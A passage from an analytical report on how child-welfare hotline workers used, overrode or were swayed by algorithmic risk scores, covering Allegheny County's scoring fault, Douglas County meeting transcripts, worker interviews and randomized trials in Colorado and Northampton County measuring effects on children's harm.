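Wrong flags look more worrying. Adding the coefficient for a wrong flag to the one for a high score gives 0.895, which corresponds to about 2.4 times the odds of screening in. Yet when investigators visited these families, the odds of services or a reopened case were less than a third of those for similar referrals (−1.445 + 0.203 = −1.242). Errors of commission would produce this pattern. The researchers treat it only as a hint, because there were just 41 wrong flags and the result for decisions (p = 0.02) missed their strict threshold, though it would have passed the usual 5% threshold.

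In the 2020 paper, workers screened in a smaller share of the wrongly flagged referrals than of flagged referrals in general. The two findings are compatible despite their apparent conflict, because a wrong flag could persuade workers less than a right one but more than no flag. The 2020 difference could also easily be chance if that sample contained a similar number of wrong flags.

The main results held when the researchers used other kinds of regression or only data from the months around the launch. Their checks also showed that the model is too simple for the data, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

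Some percentages differ between the two papers. In the reanalysis, the screen-in rate for referrals that merited a flag rose from 65% to 77%. Its overall rate after the launch was 57%, compared with about 45% in the 2020 paper. The reanalysis has 856 fewer referrals from after the launch, but even if workers had screened out all of them, dropping them would raise the 2020 paper's rate to only about 49%. The researchers probably also changed which referrals they included or what they counted as screening in.

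The levels in the 2020 paper are probably the better guide to normal practice at the hotline, because they are closer to other figures. Cheng and Chouldechova found an overall rate of 43% for 14,475 referrals between December 2016 and July 2018, and the county reports 41% for the whole time the first version was in use. The rise after the launch is almost the same in both papers, at 13 and 12 percentage points.

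### Did workers correct the scores or decide without them?

The gap between 60% and 30% is good evidence that workers did not follow the scores blindly, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the errors. A worker who never looked at the score and decided every referral from the call and the records would also seem to correct the tool's mistakes. Among referrals that showed a 12, she would be more likely to screen in those that should have shown a 17, because those families have more in their records.

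In the regression, the hotline's workers screened in referrals whose shown scores were too low more often than others with the same recomputed score. If they had perfectly corrected the low scores, the two rates would have been equal. Cheng and Chouldechova also compared referrals with the same shown score and similar allegations, and found that workers screened in the ones with scores that were too low about 12 percentage points more often. This difference is surprisingly large, because each extra point of shown score went with a rise of only 1.1 percentage points in the screen-in rate. An error would have to be about 11 points to match it, and few of the errors can have been that large.

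De-Arteaga and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the fault did not affect scores at random. They tried to predict the size of the error from other information about the case, and did substantially better than chance. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than even their recomputed scores indicated, and workers may have recognized this from the call.

The results of investigations fit this explanation, but they are not fully independent evidence. The agency can reopen a closed case only if the family has one, and a false zero could hide that kind of past involvement. This overlap can't fully explain the results, because the 2020 comparison counted only services and also found a large difference.

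The investigations may also have created part of the pattern. The county recomputed the scores from later records, and the information about a family can change as a case develops. For example, the agency may identify a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations tended to add information that raised the recomputed score, then the scores shown for referrals that workers had screened in would look too low in hindsight. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter much less than the false zeros. This is difficult to check because the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had no way to reconstruct how complete the data had been during a call.

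Scores that were too high are better evidence that the displayed score influenced workers. The worker with the note over her score would screen in fewer of these referrals than of referrals for which the same score was correct. The hotline's workers mostly screened in the two groups at similar rates. Even after adjusting for the allegations and other details, Cheng and Chouldechova found a difference of less than four percentage points. The inflated scores may have led workers to screen in more referrals, although this is also uncertain because the fault did not affect referrals at random.

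Inflated scores may also be harder to spot than scores that are too low. Three past referrals give a worker an obvious reason to doubt a score of 4, but to doubt a 16, the worker might have to know that the family's benefits record should have lowered it. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest that staff may worry more about missing harm than about investigating needlessly.

After the county fixed the fault, decisions followed the scores more closely. With the same adjustments, each extra point in the displayed score was associated with an increase of 1.9 percentage points in the screen-in rate, up from 0.6 during the fault. If workers judged families mainly from the records, their decisions would follow the corrected scores more closely, because those scores reflected the same records. But Version 2, introduced two months before the fix, had different inputs and new default recommendations,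 which could also explain the change.

Experience from before the tool's launch does not seem to have affected how workers responded to wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 workers who had screened referrals before the launch with 16 who started afterwards and 49 temporary or occasional workers. Among referrals without a flag on the screen, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen in one whose score was too low than a comparable one whose score was correct.

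These findings may apply less to other kinds of wrong advice, partly because this fault was unusually easy to work around. Workers could open the correct records themselves, and most had looked at them before the score appeared. When Hornby Zeller Associates asked screeners whether they searched again after a high score, more than 60% said they rarely or never did, mostly because they had already searched. If the records themselves had been wrong, workers could have checked the score only against the call.

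Second, most of the errors were small. A score of 13 that should have been 15 is hard to notice and matters little.

Third, "wrong" in these studies means miscalculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the child. Suppose the shown score is 8, the recomputed score is 16 and the child is safe. A worker who screens in the referral seems to have corrected the error, but the family goes through a needless investigation.

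### Did the overrides pass the break-even test?

If a flag counts as right when the recomputed score supports it, 891 of the 932 flags were right and 41 were wrong. Overriding flags therefore corrected more errors than it introduced only if workers overrode wrong flags at more than about 22 times (891/41) the rate of right ones.

The workers fell far short of this. According to the 2020 paper, they overrode 43% of the wrong flags and about 34% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.3. Combining these percentages with the 2022 counts gives a rough estimate of about 18 wrong flags and 300 right ones overridden. The 43% is very uncertain because there were few wrong flags, but the workers would have fallen short even if they had overridden every wrong flag, since the ratio would have been only 3.

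The result is similar for missing flags if we treat the absence of a flag as advice to screen out. That advice was right for 8,056 of 10,014 referrals, so the break-even ratio is about 4. In the reanalysis, workers screened in about 77% of the referrals with missing flags and 49% of those that correctly had no flag, a ratio of 1.6.

The flag marks only the highest-risk referrals, and the hotline investigates many more than that, so the absence of a flag was never advice to screen out. This test treats it as if it were, and by that measure the hotline would have done better to investigate every flagged referral and close all the others.

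A correctly calculated flag can also be the wrong advice for a family. If investigations were needed only for the roughly one in five flagged families whose children later entered foster care, the break-even ratio would fall from 22 to about 0.3, and even random overrides would meet it. Nobody can calculate the workers' actual ratio by that standard, because nobody investigated the flagged referrals they closed.

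### Correcting cases without finding the fault

A worker can decide a case well despite a wrong score and never learn that the software is broken, so the next worker faces the same fault.

Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 screeners in February 2017, about six months after the launch and two years before the fault ended. Thirteen said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and two said they often did. Asked how they responded, nine said they told a supervisor, three that they reviewed the records, and one that they had contacted the technology staff.

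These complaints would have been hard to interpret. Some screeners objected that the score had little to do with the situation the caller described, but the developers had designed the tool that way. Others said it did not reflect a family's recent progress. A supervisor who heard that a score of 6 looked too low could reasonably have blamed these known limits.

The screen didn't help either, because it showed the score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs. For instance, a zero beside "previous referrals" would have contradicted the records. But they warn that workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original data, making errors of omission more likely.

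The county found a more visible problem much sooner. For the first four months, the tool gave newborns a score of 0, which isn't on the 1-to-20 scale. The county had fixed this by the end of November 2016.

The false zeros were harder for the county to find. Just before the launch, researchers had confirmed that the system produced the right scores from historical data. But historical data are already in the final tables, so the system could pass this test even if its live searches failed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the original design called for about 1,000 variables, each calculated by its own script. The system also saved too few intermediate steps for staff to trace an error easily.

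A monthly count of flags could have revealed the fault. The developers' test implied that about 24% of referrals would be flagged. In the reanalysis, 26% should have been flagged, but only 9% were. A worker who handles a few referrals a day can't tell that there should be three times as many flags.

The county later concluded that the tool should have had automatic checks for unusual data from the start. By April 2019, the county had added a way for workers to report scores that seemed wrong and was building a system to alert staff when a variable's values changed significantly.

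## Why do hotline workers set scores aside?

Allegheny's records show what workers decided but not how they reasoned. Recorded staff meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, reveal more of the reasoning. Wildeman and three colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams of caseworkers screened 207 referrals. The teams rarely changed a decision because of a score. When they disagreed with a score, they usually found a reason why the tool must be wrong. Some of these reasons were good, but the teams could have used others just as easily to dismiss a correct score.

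### Inside the Douglas County meetings

The Douglas County Decision Aide scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home within two years. It uses 460 variables, mostly about past child-welfare referrals and public benefits. It does not use the current report or the parents' criminal records, although the teams could look up both. At the time of the recordings, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

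Each team looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. As part of a randomized trial, the county let only some teams see the score. Those teams were supposed to open it after their first discussion and then take it into account. Some of the 207 referrals went to teams without access, so fewer than 207 decisions involved a score. The average referral took 12 minutes, including about three for the first discussion.

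When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers said so and moved on. One called a match "nice". Wildeman and colleagues found no team that questioned a score it agreed with.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the teams. One team that could not decide whether to investigate opened the score, saw an 8 and found it no help. One caseworker called a 12 "very neutral", and another called such scores "useless". But the 8 was informative, because it meant that the child had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed the predicted removal rate for every score, yet the teams discussed only the score. They may have read an 8 as close to half of the maximum risk, but the score is only a rank, and removal is rare. Ignoring the difference between a 10 and a 12 was more reasonable, because predicted removal rates vary only moderately in the middle of the scale.

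Wildeman and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome, and in both, the team returned to a doubt about the case itself after seeing the score. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. One caseworker became uncomfortable with this after seeing a score of 20, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

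The researchers also used logistic regression to check whether teams were more likely to screen in referrals with higher scores. They found no association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, p = 0.72) and took this as further evidence that scores seldom changed decisions. But the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, the data are also compatible with a referral scored 15 having about 80% higher odds of being screened in than one scored 5.

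The regression also can't show whether seeing the score had an effect, which is a question for the county's trial. Allegheny's workers favoured higher-risk referrals even before they had scores, presumably because they read much of the same history the model uses. If the Douglas County teams did not favour higher-risk referrals, they were probably deciding mainly on what the caller had reported.

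### Three arguments against a score

Teams that disagreed with a score usually argued that the tool gave too much weight to the family's history or to one risk factor, or that it lacked context. It helps to ask whether each argument would apply equally well to a correct score, because a worker who rejects scores for a reason that fits all of them will override right and wrong advice at the same rate. Tom did this in the earlier example, and it made his decisions worse.

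The argument about history was sound in the case of a child injured in an altercation with the mother. The team would have investigated regardless of the score. Since the tool doesn't use the current report, even a low score would not have justified ignoring a new injury. But one caseworker also guessed that the score would have been a 1 without the parents' criminal record, which can't be right because the tool doesn't use criminal records.

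The same argument was weaker for a referral that scored 19. The team screened it out because the earlier concerns, including parental substance use, were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Every high score from this tool depends heavily on the past, which is informative. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool against hospital records that its developers had never seen. In the trial's control group, children with higher scores had more hospital visits of kinds that can indicate maltreatment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a model in another western county that gets most of its predictive power from the household's child-welfare history. That model ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not about 76% of the time, compared with 70% for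 the first AFST's removal model.

A worker who rejects a score because of a family's history therefore needs to know why that history means less than it would in another family. For example, repeated calls may have come from a parent in a custody dispute. An old conviction is harder to judge. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes an Allegheny worker who said that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of a particular parent, but workers who applied it as a general rule would dismiss correct scores along with wrong ones.

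The second argument, about single risk factors, came up when a report alleged alcohol abuse but added that the parents had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol". The tool did not use this report and had no drink-driving convictions to count, so alcohol could have raised the score only through other records, such as earlier referrals. The team could not tell whether it had. Even if they were right, removing one factor out of 460 might have lowered the score by only a point or two.

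Workers have a stronger case for setting a score aside when they can identify the record that raised it and show that the record is misleading. In Allegheny, one screener saw a mother with no child-welfare history get an automatic screen-in recommendation after the father was added to the referral, because he had children with other women whose families had long histories. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research that describes such families as "risky by association". The worker has good reason to discount the score if the father has not seen the child for years, but the higher score may be right if he moved back in last month.

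The third argument is that the tool lacks context. This is always true, so the argument is useful only when the worker can name a fact that matters. In one Douglas County case, caseworkers reasonably objected that a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. But the score left out a new step-parent with whom the child was living part of the time, so the true risk could have been lower or higher.

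In another case, a team screened out a neglect referral with a score of 19. One caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school. These facts might show that the allegation was not serious enough to investigate, but the score was a two-year forecast, and the child's long-term risk could still have been high.

Teams also screened out four referrals because the families already had a social worker or the parents had already been sent to a substance-abuse counsellor. State rules allowed caseworkers to deal with a new concern within an ongoing assessment, so this could be a good reason not to open another investigation even if the score was right.

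Caseworkers raised these arguments only against scores they disagreed with, although a score of 19 that supports an investigation depends just as much on history and lacks just as much context. This suggests that they often decided first and looked for faults in the tool afterwards. The county's procedure may have encouraged this by showing the score only after the team had formed a view. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch them. They might have responded differently with more experience or a different procedure.

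### How Allegheny workers guess at the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny, where workers had used their tool for about five years. The researchers also watched most of the interviewees work, and saw screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions.

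Most of the workers knew little about how the model worked. The county published detailed documents about it but told its staff very little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* reports on a study which found that some workers did manipulate another risk-assessment tool.

The screeners tried to work out for themselves how the model scored families. They looked through a family's records, bet on the score and then ran the tool to see who was right. Some ran it twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records affected the score. They also discussed surprising scores with colleagues in their shared office, although the official procedure assigns each referral to one screener and one supervisor.

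Many of the workers' guesses about the score were right. They had noticed that earlier referrals, younger children and more adults in a case tended to raise it. But some thought that larger families always scored higher, when the model lowers the score slightly for each additional child. One supervisor believed that receiving public benefits raised the score, though the county had removed benefits records from the model in 2018. A screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added new ones to a referral and saw its score rise.

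Workers' beliefs about what raises a score affect their decisions. A worker who thinks repeated calls explain a high score may discount it if the callers are feuding parents. This works if the calls did raise the score, but if something else did, the worker may be dismissing a correct warning. Not telling staff how the score is calculated also did not fully prevent manipulation. One worker avoided entering too many types of allegation for fear of raising the score unfairly.

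Workers also lost trust when scores changed without explanation. One supervisor ran the same referral several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. As in Douglas County, workers generally ignored scores in the middle of the range.

Some workers objected to what the score predicts, which is removal within two years, because they cared about whether a child was safe now. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. This objection is stronger than the complaint about history because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate forecast.

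Still, all four supervisors and four of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One screener found the score helpful when a report described a dirty house, because it was hard to separate real risk from their own view of how people should live. Another said they followed the score more when in a hurry.

### Pressure to agree with the score

Several Allegheny workers felt that the county did not want them to override the tool too often. They described monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one. Kawakami and colleagues report that some workers sometimes followed a high score against their own judgment to avoid being accused of not using the tool.

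In such a case, the worker noticed the contradictory information and followed the score anyway. If the score was wrong, the worker over-relied on it, but not because of automation bias. Training people to check the records more carefully would not solve this problem.

Overriding a score also took work, because workers had to justify it in writing. The designers intended this to prompt reflection and give workers a chance to report errors, but workers found it tedious and rarely got a useful reply. Some said that when the county did respond, it merely explained why the score was right. They told the researchers that they now discussed the tool's faults and disagreed with it less than they once had.

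There was also pressure to screen out referrals, because investigators sometimes complained to a supervisor about investigations that seemed pointless. The researchers watched this supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13 to avoid adding to the investigators' workload.

Workers may not realise how much the score affects them. One screener said it had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then saw the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to trigger the high-risk protocol. Workers who say in interviews that they ignore the tool may therefore be mistaken.

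These pressures may help explain why scores seem to have mattered more in Allegheny than in Douglas County. According to Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, screeners' decisions now match predicted removal risk more closely than before the tool's launch. Douglas County told its teams that no score required a particular action. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, managers also presented the score as just one more piece of information, and its small effects on decisions faded over time. But these counties differ in many other ways, and no study has varied the pressure while keeping the tool the same.

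### Senior and junior workers

Experience might also affect how much people rely on a score. Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They defined senior workers as those who had screened at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it, and junior workers as those who had started after the launch and screened at least 300.

Senior workers screened in more referrals. At a score of 13, about the average, the gap was roughly six percentage points among referrals with similar allegations and family characteristics. Junior workers followed the score more closely. Their screen-in rate rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each extra point of score, compared with 0.8 for senior workers. Between scores of 1 and 20, the rate rose by about 21 percentage points for junior workers and 15 for senior workers.

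The difference between junior and senior workers fits the idea that people who learned the job without a score rely on it less, but there are other explanations. Junior workers were also newer to screening, and new staff may rely on any guidance they get. Supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to senior workers, which might explain part of the difference. The temporary and occasional workers, who made up the rest of the staff, followed the score about as closely as the senior workers. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that they may have used the tool too rarely to come to depend on it.

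The researchers could not tell which group made better decisions. If the scores were mostly right, the junior workers may have been correct to give them more weight.

### What explains the overrides in Allegheny?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested three reasons why Allegheny's workers often made sensible decisions despite the software fault. The workers could still look up the correct records, they had learned to read those records before the tool existed, and the tool gave them a score without reasons.

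The first explanation is the most plausible. Kawakami and colleagues saw workers compare scores with information from records and callers. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised a child's score, but workers overrode the high score because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because a caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score didn't account for. But the interviews took place after the county had fixed the fault, so they can't show how workers dealt with the false zeros. No one has compared workers with and without access to the records, either. The Douglas County teams also had plenty of outside information and sometimes used it to defend doubtful decisions.

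A partial test found little support for the second explanation, because junior workers made up for scores that were too low about as well as senior workers did. Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates are precise enough to make a large disadvantage for junior workers unlikely. Senior workers' extra screen-in rate for these referrals was 14 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that junior workers' rate was at most about four points lower.

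Experience might matter more when scores are too high. Supervisors screened in flagged referrals handled by senior workers about five percentage points less often when the score was inflated than when it was correct. There was no such drop for referrals handled by other workers. Senior workers may have been better at explaining why a family did not need an investigation, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

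No study at the hotline has tested the third explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether giving reasons would help or harm. The Allegheny interviews show that people given only a score still invent reasons for it, some of them wrong. Several workers wanted the tool to list the main factors behind each score. That would correct some false beliefs, though the Douglas County teams ignored the extra information already on their screens. A later section covers controlled experiments on explanations, which give better evidence on this question.

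### When nobody remembers working without a score

Four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the AFST. Three of the four supervisors, who made the final decisions, had worked without it, but eventually nobody in either role will have that experience.

The first junior workers showed no sign of lacking the skill to question scores. They worked in the same office as their senior colleagues, who handled 41% of the referrals, so they could ask for advice and overhear how others read a family's history. If they learned to question scores this way, the skill could fade as the senior workers leave.

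The guessing games could also change workers' judgment. A screener who reads a family's records to predict the score is practising a different skill from deciding whether a child needs a visit. Over time, workers might come to see whatever the model scores highly as risky. They would then agree with its scores more often without feeling any pressure, and would be less likely to notice its mistakes. This is speculative, since no study has followed workers long enough to find out.

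De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that new staff may need training in how to use the other sources of information. Cheng and Chouldechova urge agencies to preserve what experienced workers know. An agency could check whether these efforts are working by hiding the score on a random sample of referrals and comparing new workers' decisions with the hidden scores and with what investigators later find. Deliberately showing workers false scores would be unethical, but hiding correct ones would at least show whether they can still assess a family from the call and the records alone.

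## Do children fare better when workers see a score?

Researchers have hidden scores at random in three counties to test the tool rather than the staff. The best evidence on children's health comes from the trial in a large Colorado county. Children there had fewer injuries when workers could see a score, even though the workers didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often than before.

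### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* covers 4,681 children who appeared on referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five people, led by a supervisor, met each morning to decide which referrals to investigate. The teams screened in about 30% of the referrals.

The tool worked like Douglas County's, scoring children on past records and not on the current report. The predicted chance of removal within two years was only 14% for a fairly high score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. Teams were free to ignore the score, and no score triggered a default decision. They recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

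When a household first appeared, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Teams opened the tool for every family, so they followed the same routine whether or not a score appeared.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They counted six kinds of visit: urgent or emergency visits, injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, visits involving drugs or alcohol, assaults and self-harm, and confirmed maltreatment. They then combined the counts into a "harm index":

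- *z* for each kind of visit = (the child's count − the control group's average) / the control group's standard deviation
- harm index = the average of the six *z* values, rescaled so that the control group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1

The index gives rare kinds of visits as much weight as common ones. Children who score very high have usually had an unusual number of visits of several kinds, which is a better sign of maltreatment than one broken arm.

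### What happened to the children

The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). If showing the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 22. For scale, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children.

Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. The estimate in a 2025 version of the paper was a fall of 29%. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six changes was individually significant at the 5% level.

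The clearest difference was among the children who suffered most. About 1.5% of the control group had an index in the top 1% of all children in the trial, compared with about 0.6% of the group with visible scores (p = 0.004). This means about 20 fewer children had extreme levels of harm. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial. They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, so they also tried other methods, which gave similar results. The weakest result, from a simple count of visits, was a 13% fall (p = 0.10).

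Programming errors complicated the random assignment. The developers who ran it accidentally overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. A repair in March 2021 then moved 80 children from the control group to the group whose scores were shown. It also assigned siblings with no listed mother one at a time, and showed the whole family's scores if any of them drew that group. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of joining the control group instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings. They also tested how much the 80 children could matter by assuming that none of them had any harmful visits. Under that assumption, the reduction in the index shrank to 0.04 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

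For 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, the teams looked for a score and couldn't get one. These children did no better than the control group, as we would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score. But there were only about 300 of them, too few to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the main result.

A modest benefit seems more likely than none. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cost $280,000 over two years and saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of 20 children. The figure of 20 comes from the unplanned analysis of extreme harm, and many of those children may have suffered maltreatment before the trial. Even a quarter of the estimated savings, though, would exceed the initial cost.

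### Better choices without more high scores

Judged by investigation rates alone, the tool looks useless. The overall rate did not change when workers could see the score. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and seeing the score barely changed this.

Sensible decisions can still produce a flat pattern. As in Allegheny, the law determines some decisions regardless of the score. In the year before the referral, investigators had also already seen 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them might have added little.

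Seeing the score changed which children workers chose to investigate at a given level of risk. The most direct evidence is that children screened out when the score was visible later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than children screened out in the control group (p < 0.10). Nobody had investigated either group, so the difference should mostly reflect better choices about whom not to investigate.

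Results for the investigated children support the same conclusion. Investigators, who did not use the score, found injuries on 11% of the children whom teams had screened in with its help, compared with 6% in the control group. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to screen in those with *less* hospital-recorded harm over the previous six months, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. The gap disappeared when teams could see the score, although they could not see the hospital records.

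If these better choices explain the results, the investigations must have helped a lot. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk at the start. Workers screened out 70% of the children, so if risk in that group was 0.06 standard deviations lower than in the control group, risk among the other 30% must have been 0.14 higher. But total harm fell by 0.05, so the investigated children must have ended up with about 0.03 less harm than investigated children in the control group. By this rough calculation, each investigation must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than one in the control group did.

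The measured benefit is more than a third of the gap between children who entered foster care and everyone else, which is a lot to expect from better-chosen visits. Only 3% of investigated children in the county enter foster care within 90 days. A benefit that large could occur if workers got much better at choosing the children a visit could help. Otherwise, luck probably accounts for some of it.

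Grimon and Mills favour the explanation that workers chose children who would benefit from a visit instead of those at the highest risk. Suppose one child scores 20, but a social worker already visits every week. Another scores 9, but the mother's violent ex-partner has just moved back in. An investigation would do more for the second child, even though the first may be more likely to enter foster care.

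### Did the score redirect attention?

If workers weren't following the score, it must have helped in some other way. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes teams typed during their discussions.

The researchers trained a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics revealed which teams had seen a score. Given one discussion with a score and one without, the method could tell which was which about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the discussions changed only slightly.

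The researchers then searched for words related to what the tool summarises. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of discussions, compared with 59% for teams without it (p = 0.059). They used words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", in 69%, compared with 65% (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills conclude that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. The evidence fits this but is weak. A team might type "prior" only because it was discussing what the score was based on.

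The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases. About half of the discussions included a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in these cases and did not fall in the rest. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes. This makes sense if the score helps most when workers don't know what to do.

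Grimon and Mills set out a simple model of how a score could help workers who don't follow it. A worker can't observe a child's true risk, *r*, but gets a noisy impression of it, *m* = *r* + *ε*. The worker's best estimate combines this impression with the average risk of all children, *α*:

- estimated risk = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*
- *γ* = V(*r*) / [V(*r*) + V(*ε*)]

V(*r*) is the variance of true risk and V(*ε*) is the variance of the noise. The errors that remain have a variance of V(*r*)V(*ε*) / [V(*r*) + V(*ε*)]. If both variances are 1, the worker puts a weight of one half on the impression, and the errors have a variance of one half. Suppose a quick summary of the family's history leaves more time to think about the call, which halves V(*ε*). The weight then rises to two thirds and the variance of the errors falls to one third.

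In the model, children suffer only when workers underestimate their risk, and the harm grows with the square of the mistake. Reducing the noise therefore prevents harm mainly by preventing the worst misjudgments, which matches the trial's results for the most harmed 1%. But the model assumes that the score reduces noise, so it isn't evidence that the score does so.

The trial also doesn't show that workers needed the number itself. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, high or low, would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. A trial that compared the score with a plain reminder to check the records could show whether the number matters. A reminder would also cost much less.

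### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The score predicted harm well, so children might have been even safer if the algorithm had made the decisions. The county couldn't legally test this, so Grimon and Mills estimated the effect from the control group, where workers decided without a score.

They ranked the control children by score and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share that the workers investigated. They then worked out each child's harm index under the algorithm's decisions:

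| | Algorithm investigates | Algorithm does not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Harm as observed | Harm as observed, assuming the child did not need the investigation |
| **Workers did not investigate** | max(*y* − *R*, *H*) | Harm as observed |

Here *y* is the child's observed harm index, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *H* is the index of a child with no harmful visits. If an investigation prevents 0.5 standard deviations of harm, a child with an index of 0.8 would have ended up at 0.3. A child with no harmful visits stays at *H*, because the index can't go lower. Nobody knows the true value of *R*, so the researchers tried a wide range.

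Workers with the score did better than the algorithm alone for any benefit below one standard deviation, and about as well for larger benefits. One standard deviation is roughly twice the gap between children who entered foster care and other children, so the smaller benefits are more realistic.

The assumptions favor the algorithm. Because workers' decisions had little to do with the score, the algorithm would cancel roughly 70% of their investigations. The calculation assumes that none of these did any good, but that the algorithm's new investigations would have a benefit of *R*. If the workers' investigations also protected children, as the trial's main result implies, the algorithm alone would have done worse than estimated.

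Even so, the gap between workers with the score and the algorithm alone was within the margin of error at realistic values of *R*. The case for complementarity is therefore incomplete. The trial gives fairly good evidence that workers did better with the score than without it. It shows only that the algorithm alone did not come out ahead of workers with the score, even though the calculation favored the algorithm.

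A better algorithm might help children more. Grimon and Mills also considered a hypothetical perfect algorithm that selects for investigation the 30% of children who would suffer the most harm. It would outperform workers who see the score if an investigation prevented more than half a standard deviation of harm. No real model can predict harm perfectly, but one that also used the current report might come closer than this tool did.

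### Would a mandatory threshold have helped?

A county could also leave most decisions to workers but require an investigation above a certain score. Allegheny's high-risk protocol is a softer version of this rule, because a supervisor can still override it. Such a rule could only help by reaching children whom workers would otherwise screen out. To see whether it would have helped in Colorado, Grimon and Mills therefore compared later harm among screened-out children with high and low scores.

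When teams could not see scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out went on to have an average harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average. When teams could see scores, the figure was about 0.1. The difference is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). A mandatory rule might therefore have prevented a lot of harm when workers could not see the score, but much less when they could, because they were already finding most of the children in danger without investigating more high scorers overall.

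This exercise assumes that children who later suffer more harm would have gained more from an investigation. That may be wrong for a teenager who keeps getting hurt in fights that the parents can't prevent. The rule would also add investigations. An agency without spare staff would have to drop others, and the estimate leaves out any harm to the children in those cases.

### Northampton County

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, workers responded to high scores more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. During investigations, supervisors saw the score next to the usual case records as they decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Baron told StateScoop (*Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*) that the model predicts whether a child will be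 removed from home within two years, and that a high score is not an instruction to remove the child.

Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often when supervisors could see the score. Little changed for lower-risk children. The score also reduced later referrals for maltreatment. According to StateScoop, Baron took this as a sign of improved safety.

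Fewer referrals are encouraging, but extra foster placements could reduce referrals without making any child safer, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might report. Referrals can also be a poor measure of harm. In the Colorado trial, repeat referrals fell by only 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%. Repeat referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, though neither change was statistically significant.

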